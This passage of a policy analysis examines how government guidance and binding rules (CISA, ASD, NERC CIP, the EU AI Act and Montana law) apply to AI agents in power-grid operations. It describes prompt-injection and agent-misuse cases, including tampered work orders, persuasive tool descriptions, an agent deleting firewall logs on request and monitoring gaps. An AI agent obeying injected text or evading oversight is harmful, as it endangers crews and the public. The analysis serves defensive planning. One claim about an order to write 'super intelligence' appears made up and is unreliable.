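Most government guidance on AI agents in critical infrastructure is non-binding. Two documents deal with the subject directly. Nine agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in spring 2026. US guidance on securing industrial networks also matters because it affects where an agent's model can run.

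### How specific the advice is

CISA and its partners state in a disclaimer that following the December principles is voluntary. They give almost no numbers outside an invented example, in which a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims for 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and it caps data collection at 80% of its network's bandwidth. The agencies give no acceptable error rate for any real use.

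The spring guidance from ASD and its partners contains more than 100 recommended practices. An auditor could easily check some of them, such as denying agents write access to logs, but would have little to measure for others, such as building AI literacy. The agencies sort the practices by stage, from design to operation, but not by urgency, so a utility that can adopt only ten must decide for itself which matter most.

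More detailed guidance is possible. The Pentagon's November 2025 guidance for military operational technology lists 84 minimum activities and 21 advanced ones, according to Federal News Network's *Five stages to secure military operational technology using zero trust* (2026). But some vagueness is hard to avoid in the joint documents, because they have to suit dams, waterworks and traffic systems in several countries, while the Pentagon was writing for a single department.

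### Five groups of risk

ASD and its partners divide the risks of agents into five groups and illustrate each with an invented case. The table pairs each case with one measure from their guidance that would help.

| Risk group | The agencies' example | A measure that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An intruder takes over a minor tool, then uses a purchasing agent's broad access to alter contracts and approve payments | Give the agent credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment it needs them |
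| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on an old permission check after an intruder has compromised its scheduling component | Check permission again at every request |
| Behaviour | An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes them | Hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it |
| Structure | Agents overload the system by handing tasks back and forth, then pick a malicious tool that feeds them false information | Allow only listed tools and versions, and verify them regularly |
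| Accountability | A chain of agents approves a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide which agent caused it | Record all exchanges between agents in a single log |

None of these cases involves industrial equipment, but most of them also apply to it. The purchasing agent is a confused deputy, like the agent that opened a line for the weather server. The agencies also list misrouted requests among the structural risks. Their list of permitted tools would stop a call to a fake switching server, but not a call to a permitted tool with the wrong line number.

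The advice to keep persuasive language out of tool descriptions is well supported, since GPT-5 usually chose the tool whose description praised it in MCP Security Bench. An attacker will not follow this advice, so a utility would have to enforce it when approving a tool and again whenever the tool's description changes.

The agencies' advice to have agents check one another has weaker support. They suggest using a second agent to test new tasks against policy, having redundant agents validate each other's outputs, and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. But in most of the teams that Xie and colleagues tested, one planted error spread to every agent, even where some agents were assigned to review. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend requiring a human's approval in addition to the agents' consensus.

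The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They ask each organisation to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, rather than defining low risk themselves. They also describe a phased deployment in which an agent gains autonomy as its operators gain experience, and they urge particular caution until standards and test methods mature. The restriction therefore seems to be a starting point that the agencies expect to relax.

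### Language models in operational technology

Under the December document's four principles, operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff, establish whether the job needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance from CISA and its partners covers language models and agents, as well as older kinds of machine learning that many plants already use.

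The agencies place these technologies on the Purdue model, which arranges an industrial network in levels from sensors and valves (level 0) up to business systems (levels 4 and 5). Predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, while language models run at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the operator has exported from the control network. An agent that sends commands through SCADA would act at level 2, well below where the agencies expect language models to run.

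The guidance's firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. How much this rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision, and the document cites two definitions. The definition in the international standard IEC 61508 concerns safety that depends on electronic systems working correctly, most obviously protective equipment. NIST's is broader and covers anything that can cause death, injury or damage to equipment. Opening a heavily loaded line could damage equipment, so it would be a safety decision under NIST's definition but arguably not under IEC 61508's.

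For human oversight, the agencies distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. A recommendation can go through the operator's existing process for approving changes. With active systems, problems can escalate before anyone notices, so the agencies advise operators to "limit" active control without a human in the loop, which is weaker than a ban. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest requiring a human decision when a safety threshold or an alternative sensor indicates a problem.

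The agencies also want staff to know how to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. This advice applies to the shared-evidence failures that Xia later measured. But checking another sensor helps only if that sensor is independent, and the agencies do not explain how to establish that.

Failsafe operation means that the plant can keep running when the AI fails. The agencies ask operators to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to add AI failures and ways to bypass the AI to their emergency procedures. They also ask operators to choose performance thresholds that trigger the switch. Choosing these could be difficult for an agent, because a manipulated agent may perform well until it issues a harmful command.

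The agencies' most consequential recommendation may be their preference for designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system without giving it persistent access back into the network. An agent connected this way can study the grid and draft plans, but it cannot operate a breaker. A utility that wants its agent to send commands has to open an inbound path, which the agencies would prefer to avoid.

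### Zero trust and a model in the cloud

Zero trust is a security approach in which no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside the network. The system keeps checking each one in case an intruder has got in. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA published in April 2026 with four other US departments and agencies, applies this approach to industrial networks, where equipment may be decades old and an interruption can be dangerous. Its advice covers industrial networks in general, so a utility has to work out how it applies to an AI agent.

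Checking identity does little to stop a manipulated agent, because the agent has valid credentials. Assuming a breach is more useful, since it leads a utility to limit what any one account can reach.

In the guide, CISA also advises operators to divide the network into zones that can keep critical functions running with little outside help. An agent with a cloud-hosted model stops working if the utility cuts its outside connection during an attack, because at every step its program must send the conversation to the model and wait for the next tool call.

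CISA discusses a similar problem with security software that depends on its vendor's servers. It recommends placing a server in a buffer zone to download updates and pass them on, so that equipment on the control network never contacts the vendor directly. This works because updates can be delayed. A similar relay could keep an agent's vendor away from the control network, but the agent would still fail when the outside connection went down.

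Hosting the model on site would solve this problem, but it would probably mean using an open-weight model, and open-weight models were far easier to hijack in Google DeepMind's swarm test. A utility that hosts its own model for resilience would therefore have to rely more on narrow permissions and a physical gate.

Operators should decide in advance when to disconnect systems and who may order it. CISA wants them to work out which functions can continue in isolation and for how long, and its CI Fortify initiative also concerns planning for isolation. Isolation would cut a utility off from a cloud-hosted agent, so its isolation plan would have to cover every job the agent does, including half-finished ones. Losing an agent that only drafts plans would inconvenience staff, but if the agent was partway through a switching sequence, they would have to finish it by hand.

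Credentials can also fail when a control network is isolated. Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do, but they work only while the service that issues them is reachable. If that service is in the cloud, staff in an isolated control room could lose access within minutes. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports that Justin Chin of the identity company Ping Identity made a related point about single sign-on at an industry event in December and advised agencies to register contractors locally in advance. It is safer to issue the agent's tokens inside the control network and give staff a separate emergency login, which CISA regards as non-negotiable.

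CISA also tells operators not to connect the identity systems of the office and control networks directly. An agent that works in the office should therefore use a separate account to reach the switching server. It would also have to enter through a jump host, a hardened computer that serves as the only way in for remote users. Privileged access from outside should also require multifactor authentication, which is awkward for an agent because a program cannot present a badge or answer a phone. A person could log in for the agent at the start of each session, but would then be approving access before knowing what commands the agent would propose.

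The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued its own zero-trust guidance on 8 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the guidance is mainly for owners of defence and national security systems but also addresses infrastructure operators, and the NSA's announcement set no deadline. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA warned of new risks and attack surfaces from AI in operational technology. It also reports that an executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so utilities looking for newer guidance should search for both terms.

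### Standards still in draft

CISA and its partners acknowledged in December that international AI standards mostly address ordinary IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that industrial sites need. NIST has not yet closed this gap. On 21 September 2026 it released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), with comments open until 30 November. The draft expands the coverage of water systems and cloud connections and adds advice on zero trust, but NIST does not list AI agents among the main changes. NIST was also still collecting comments in November on its separate project on agent identity. For now, utilities themselves have to combine the advice on agents with the advice on industrial networks.

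### An agent that drafts switching orders

A switching order is a written sequence of steps for taking equipment out of service so that a crew can work on it safely. Suppose a utility wants an agent to draft these orders from the maintenance request, the network model and the utility's switching rules. An engineer would check each draft, and control room staff would carry it out.

The table applies the two joint documents to this agent. Even the advice in the middle column is voluntary.

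| Question | What the agencies advise | What the utility has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent carry out the order by itself? | No. High-impact actions need a person's approval first | Which switching steps count as high-impact |
| May it draft the order? | Only if the task is low-risk | Whether drafting is low-risk |
| Who decides when a person must approve? | The designers or the utility, never the agent | What the approver sees, and how long they have |
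| Which account does it use? | Its own, with the fewest permissions the task allows | Whether it may read contractors' free text |
| How does it get grid data? | The control network pushes the data out | How old the data may be |
| Where does the model run? | The utility should ask vendors whether the product can run on site | Whether resilience outweighs a weaker model |
| What happens if it fails? | Staff return to the conventional method | What counts as failure |
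| Who answers for a mistake? | The utility should assign responsibility in advance | Whom to name |

The most important open question is whether drafting is low-risk. It may be, because a draft is only text and has no effect on the grid until people act on it, and the engineer who reviews the order should catch mistakes.

But crews' lives depend on these orders. A draft that omits the step of connecting a line to earth leaves the crew unprotected if someone switches the line back on by mistake. An engineer who approves that draft without noticing the omission has in effect left a safety decision to a language model, which the December principles advise against.

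Suppose the utility issues 1,000 orders a year and the agent makes a dangerous mistake in one draft in 200. Reviewers would then see five dangerous drafts a year. If they caught three out of four, about the same share as Hossain's volunteers caught with the best approval screen, about one a year would get through. The agencies set no limit on this number. A reasonable test would be to compare it with the number of dangerous orders that get through when engineers write them, but few utilities are likely to have counted those.

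The stricter reading seems better unless something besides the reviewer's attention can stop a faulty draft from reaching the crew. For planned work, a utility could use ordinary software to check every step against the switching rules and simulate each intermediate state, days before the work starts. With that check and an engineer's review, drafting could reasonably count as low-risk. In an emergency, when the order has to go out within minutes, there may be no time for a proper review, and the agencies' advice then suggests not using the agent.

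### Cost and staffing

Some specialists doubt that operators can keep up with the advice. After the December principles came out, the security company e2e-assure warned that security controls in operational technology lagged behind the advice, according to Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*. At the December event, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate said that old industrial equipment often lacks the computing power for modern protections, MeriTalk reports. He also warned against letting security software fix problems automatically, because it might interrupt a service such as the clean water supply.

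CISA concedes that tools for tracking every device may cost too much to install across a whole network, and suggests covering the most important parts first. It also accepts that some operators cannot afford a separate system for testing software updates, and tells them to ask vendors how they test the updates.

The guide's procedures still assume a fairly large staff. CISA describes a typical review board that examines each change from five angles: engineering, safety, operations, maintenance, and physical limits such as power and weight. It also wants operators to review their incident plans at least every quarter and test them at least once a year. At a waterworks with three employees, the same person might have to propose a change and review it from several of those angles, which defeats much of the purpose of the review. When it launched the guide, CISA (2026) offered services, tools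 and training to organisations at every level of maturity. These could make up for a lack of expertise, but a small utility would still need to find the staff time.

The advice on buying AI has a similar weakness. CISA and its partners tell operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose where their models run, let customers turn AI features off, and report signs that the AI can give improper advice. A large utility can insist on such terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard contract. The document lists its contributors as BP, five technology and security companies, and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations, so it is unclear whether any small utility contributed.

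Small operators may also have more urgent problems than agents. Attacks in 2026 hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, and many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, according to Greig (2026) in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*. In October an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, cited these attacks when it asked CISA for mandatory rules. According to Mascellino (2026) in *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*, the proposal covers only equipment that federal agencies own. It would therefore not apply to a town's waterworks.

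For a utility of that size, the most affordable advice in either joint document is to consider first whether a simpler tool would do the job. If one would, the utility can keep agents off its control network and spend the money on password security instead.

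## Binding rules for infrastructure operators

Regulators can penalize a utility for violating North America's reliability standards or, from December 2027, the EU's duties for high-risk AI, but not for disregarding the joint guidance. Legislators and regulators wrote most of the binding rules with human operators and ordinary software in mind. Whether a rule applies to an AI agent depends mainly on which systems the agent can access and what job it does.

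### Which systems the North American standards cover

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) recounts that Congress made them enforceable in 2005. Fines can exceed a million dollars per violation per day. The cybersecurity standards, prefixed CIP for critical infrastructure protection, apply to the bulk power system, roughly the transmission grid and the larger power plants. They do not cover waterworks or most local distribution.

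The main test is whether the loss or misuse of a computer could harm the bulk grid within 15 minutes. A computer running an agent that can open L-214 clearly meets this test, and one running an agent that drafts next month's outage plan does not. The utility then classes each covered system as high, medium or low impact, and the strictest requirements apply to the top two classes.

Those classes cover a shrinking share of the grid. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most of the operational technology used for generation, transmission and balancing is now outside them. In March 2026, FERC approved rules requiring password protection for remote users and intrusion detection for low-impact systems, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. Multi-factor authentication is still only suggested for those systems.

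### Access and the electronic perimeter

CIP-004 requires training and a background check for people with electronic access to the more important systems. An agent can't undergo a background check, so in practice the utility would authorise the agent's account and vet the staff who manage it. This would not cover people who can influence the agent without logging in to anything on the control network. For example, a contractor who edits work orders would not need a background check, but the text they write may determine which power line the agent disconnects.

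CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter around these systems. Traffic may cross it only at controlled points, and the utility must record a reason for each permitted connection and block all other traffic by default. This helps against a fake switching server, because the agent could not connect to an unlisted address, but it does little against a tampered work order that arrives over a permitted connection. The standard also requires utilities to look for malicious communications, but an instruction for an agent to open a line looks like ordinary maintenance text.

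People who log in from outside must use an intermediate system and multi-factor authentication, but it is unclear whether AI agents must do the same. NERC's glossary has long defined this "interactive remote access" as access that a person initiates, and it excludes communication between systems. An agent that logs in by itself seems to be excluded, but if an operator's request started the session, an auditor could reasonably argue that a person initiated it. A utility would be safer routing the agent through the intermediate system in both cases.

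FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), a rule approved in March, may add to the uncertainty. It updates 11 CIP standards for virtual machines, and several provisions contain the phrase "per system capability", which lets a utility use other safeguards where a system cannot meet a requirement. A utility might invoke the phrase for an agent that cannot present a second authentication factor. FERC was concerned that utilities would grant themselves exceptions, and it told NERC to oversee how they use the phrase.

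### Updates and suppliers

CIP-010 governs changes to software on high- and medium-impact systems. The utility must authorise each change, check that it does not weaken the required security controls and, for high-impact systems, test it first where feasible. An agent's behaviour can change in ways that this procedure was not designed to catch:

| Change | Does CIP-010 apply? |
|---|---|
| The utility installs a new model file on its own server | Yes, as a software change |
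| A cloud vendor updates the model it hosts | Doubtful, because nothing changes on the utility's own computers |
| An engineer rewrites the agent's standing instructions | Depends on whether the utility treats them as custom software |
| The owner of an outside tool server edits a tool's description | Probably not |
| The agent saves a note for later sessions | Almost certainly not |

Even in the first row, the required test checks only whether controls such as passwords, open ports and malware protection still work. A new model that obeys injected instructions twice as often as the old one would pass, because none of those controls has changed. *AI in the Control Room*, by the training company HSI, notes that the CIP standards were not written for self-learning or frequently updated systems. It advises utilities to decide for themselves who approves a model and how to track updates.

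CIP-013 requires utilities to have a supply-chain risk plan that addresses, among other things, how vendors of covered systems report security incidents, disclose known vulnerabilities and let customers verify that software is genuine. A developer usually knows roughly how often its model obeys injected text, but may not consider this a vulnerability under the standard because there is no specific bug to fix. A utility should therefore ask for this rate in its contract. An engineer who downloads a free MCP server has no vendor to negotiate with.

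### Certified operators

Under the personnel standard PER-003, the organisations that run the bulk grid must staff real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. An AI agent cannot hold one, so it cannot replace the operator on shift.

PER-003 does not require the certified operator to approve every command. Automatic generation control has adjusted the output of power plants every few seconds for decades without anyone approving each adjustment. An agent could presumably work under a certified operator in the same way. The standard sets no limit on how much work the operator may delegate or how many agents one person may supervise.

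The operating standards also impose duties that apply regardless of the tools used. A transmission operator must ensure that the grid, including the effect of possible outages, is assessed at least every 30 minutes. If it gives this job to an agent that cannot complete an N-1 test, the transmission operator has broken the rule, whatever the vendor promised about the agent.

### What NERC and FERC have proposed

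The standards contain no provisions for or against AI, but utilities still cannot use it wherever they like, as a practitioner explains in a post on Energy Central. NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, summarised by the American Public Power Association, is not binding.

In its January 2026 roadmap, NERC recommends no AI-specific changes to its standards, although it based the roadmap on a list of risks that includes attacks on AI tools. Its example of such an attack is a poisoned dataset that makes an automated voltage system move transformer settings back and forth until customers lose power. The example does not involve planted instructions. The near-term changes that NERC does recommend concern multi-factor authentication, encryption on public telecommunications networks and faster work on cloud services.

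The industry's own ranking helps to explain this. NERC's *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists attacks on AI tools 18th among the 34 risks in a survey that drew 88 responses. The survey took place in July 2025, a year before agents broke into Hugging Face, and 43 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks, so the exact position may not mean much.

FERC's recent cybersecurity orders deal with other problems. According to MRO (2026), the regional reliability body for the Midwest, FERC in 2025 approved CIP-015-1, which requires monitoring of network traffic inside the security perimeter, and ordered NERC to extend the standard to some systems outside it. This monitoring might reveal an agent contacting equipment it had never used before. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres by the end of the year, but that order treats AI as a large customer whose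 demand can change almost instantly, not as something that operates the grid.

The proposed rules that would affect agents most cover utilities' use of the cloud. The current standards assume that a utility owns and controls its computers, as HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) explains. NERC's drafting team is therefore writing a parallel "100-series", which Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes as more flexible and better suited to outside providers. Each utility would write a security plan stating which controls it runs and which the cloud company runs. According to NERC's *Standard Authorization Request (SAR)* (2024), the series is meant to allow cloud services, not to require them. It was still unapproved and unenforceable in August 2026, according to HSI's *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026).

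### When the EU treats a grid agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the provider intends it as a "safety component" in managing and operating the electricity supply. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the same applies to water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure.

The Act's formal definition of a safety component is broader than the description in Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the preamble. The definition covers components that perform a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property. The recital refers to systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as systems for monitoring water pressure. It excludes systems used only for cybersecurity.

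An agent that monitors the grid for overloads and cuts load to prevent damage would be a safety component under either description. An agent that handles dispatch, deciding how much each power plant generates, would meet the formal definition because its failure could overload a line and endanger people. But a grid cannot function without dispatch, so under the recital this agent would be part of normal operation and not a safety component. On that reading, fewer legal duties would apply to the agent with more control over the grid.

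The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions in May 2026, with examples it does not regard as exhaustive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the high-risk category under the guidelines as narrow, because a system must meet several conditions at once to fall within it. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could take the wider view. The Act also has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasons.

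A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model for office work has not supplied a high-risk system. If a utility connects the model to grid equipment as a safety component, the utility takes on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than those of an ordinary user.

### Duties from December 2027

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses in the same annex. Arthur Cox's comparison of the old and new deadlines gives the same date. McCann FitzGerald notes that the substance of the duties is otherwise unchanged.

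The Act calls the organisation that uses a system its deployer. For an agent that counts as high-risk, the work is divided as follows:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Assign trained, competent people with authority to intervene |
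| Robustness | Protect against errors and manipulated inputs | Follow the instructions for use and monitor the system |
| Serious incidents | Report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days | Tell the provider immediately |

The robustness duty is the closest thing in these laws to a rule on prompt injection. The Act requires appropriate measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which would include a false step in a work order. But it sets no maximum success rate for attacks and does not require tests in which the attacker adapts. For this class of system, the provider may assess its own compliance without an outside body. A provider could therefore present a good score against fixed attacks as evidence, and regulators would have to decide whether to accept it.

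The oversight duty is more specific than anything in the CIP standards. Providers must even make overseers aware of automation bias.

The Act deals with updates better than CIP-010 does. It requires a new assessment when a change affects the system's compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing expected changes in advance, so the rule's effect depends largely on how broadly regulators let it describe them. As originally adopted, the Act also exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A utility that installs an agent in November 2027 might avoid the duties for a time, though replacing the underlying model could end the exemption.

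### The electricity cybersecurity code

Since June 2024, the EU has also had a network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows, Delegated Regulation 2024/1366. National authorities identify the organisations whose failure would have a high or critical impact on those flows. These organisations must assess their risks, apply minimum or advanced controls and set security requirements for suppliers. These duties take effect in stages.

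The code has no special rules for agents, but an agent inside a protected part of the network is subject to the same controls as other software there. The code can also apply to aggregators, because EU electricity law counts aggregation as part of the electricity business. The NERC standards have no equivalent.

Organisations covered by the code must report a serious cyberattack within four hours of learning that it is reportable. The deadline could apply if the agent opened L-214 after someone tampered with a work order, but not if it simply confused L-241 with L-214, because that would not be an attack. The AI Act's incident rule includes malfunctions, so it could cover such a mistake, but only if the system is high-risk and the consequences were serious enough.

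### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana has a law specifically for AI-controlled infrastructure, but it requires very little. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), an organisation must write a reasonable risk management policy when a "critical" AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility in whole or in part. Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) lists power plants, substations and switching stations among such facilities.

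The duty arises only after the organisation has deployed the system, and the Act sets no deadline. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's, but need not follow it. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, so a utility with suitable NERC paperwork may need to do nothing more. The Act sets no penalty for having no policy. One of the standards it cites, "ISO/IEC 4200", appears to be a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001.

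An earlier version was much stricter. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that it required the ability to switch off the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The draft text in the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) also required a fallback plan that the organisation would test and review every year. Legislators removed both requirements, which would have been useful against a manipulated agent.

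The definition of a critical system may exempt language-model agents. To count as critical, a system must make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. The Act also excludes technology that communicates in natural language to give information, make recommendations or "generate other content", provided that an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. Most commercial language models come with such a policy. A utility could argue that even a command to open a breaker is generated content. A court would probably reject this argument for an agent that operates equipment, since the exclusion seems aimed at chatbots.

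The rest of the Act requires any state or local restriction on the lawful use of computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A Montana regulator could probably justify a shutdown rule for agents in substations, but it would have to defend the rule against that test.

Other states have considered similar bills. New Hampshire's went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reports that Ohio and South Dakota were also considering bills and that one in Idaho had failed in committee. The New Hampshire bill and ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, both list a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure as a compelling interest. That would allow a state to require such a policy but would not by itself oblige any utility to write one.

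### A cloud agent that only recommends

Suppose a transmission operator uses an agent on a vendor's cloud to suggest ways to relieve overloaded lines. The control network pushes data out to the agent, and a certified operator decides what to do.

The rules on information are fairly clear. If an AI agent's prompts contain details that could help an intruder, such as device addresses or security settings, the utility must control who can read them, including which of the vendor's staff. A revision of CIP-004 in force since January 2024 removed an unintended obstacle to storing such information in the cloud, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*.

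It is less clear whether the agent itself is a covered system. Control centres commonly treat state estimators as covered because operators rely on them in real time, even though state estimators do not open breakers. The same reasoning should apply to the agent if operators come to act on its advice within minutes, though the utility can argue that the operator's decision separates the advice from any harm. A covered agent could hardly stay in the cloud under the current standards, so a utility has a strong incentive to describe its agent as a planning aid. Auditors would need to check how operators use it.

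In the EU, an agent that only advises could still be high-risk, since a water-pressure monitor can be high-risk and may also only warn people. An agent meant to warn of dangerous overloads could be high-risk, while one that suggests cheaper schedules probably is not. Montana's exclusion for natural-language tools almost certainly covers both.

### An agent that controls solar inverters

Suppose a distribution utility's agent sends output limits to an aggregator, whose cloud platform passes them to 10,000 rooftop inverters of 5 kilowatts each. The inverters can produce 50 megawatts in total. A false command could switch them all off or make their output rise and fall together.

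In the US, the CIP standards do not cover most of this route. NERC states in its roadmap that aggregators are not subject to enforceable minimum security requirements. It describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over an aggregator's platform and sends signals to thousands of inverters, causing frequency oscillations. Yet for aggregators it recommends only continued monitoring.

The owner of a single 50-megawatt solar farm connected at high voltage now has to register with NERC, but the CIP standards do not cover such plants yet. NERC plans to study whether they need minimum cybersecurity requirements. If a transmission operator's control centre ran the agent, the standards would cover the agent's computer but still not the aggregator. The current encryption rule protects only links between control centres.

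The European code could cover the whole chain down to the aggregator's platform if national authorities classify both companies as having a high or critical impact, but an aggregator with only 50 megawatts may well be too small to qualify. Under the AI Act, the purpose of the commands again matters. An agent that limits solar output to prevent dangerous voltages has a good claim to be a safety component, but one that sends the same limits to earn more in the electricity market may not, even though the inverters would respond to a false command from either agent in the same way.

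The agent would make decisions and not just recommendations, so Montana's exclusion for chatbots should not apply. It is unclear whether 10,000 roofs amount to an "electric generating facility". If they do, the utility would have to write a policy at some point after the agent started sending commands.

None of these rules specifically requires the utility to calculate a command's effect before sending it or check the voltage with a meter the aggregator does not control. A European regulator might infer such a requirement from the duty of robustness if the agent is high-risk. Elsewhere, the utility or the aggregator would have to adopt those checks voluntarily.
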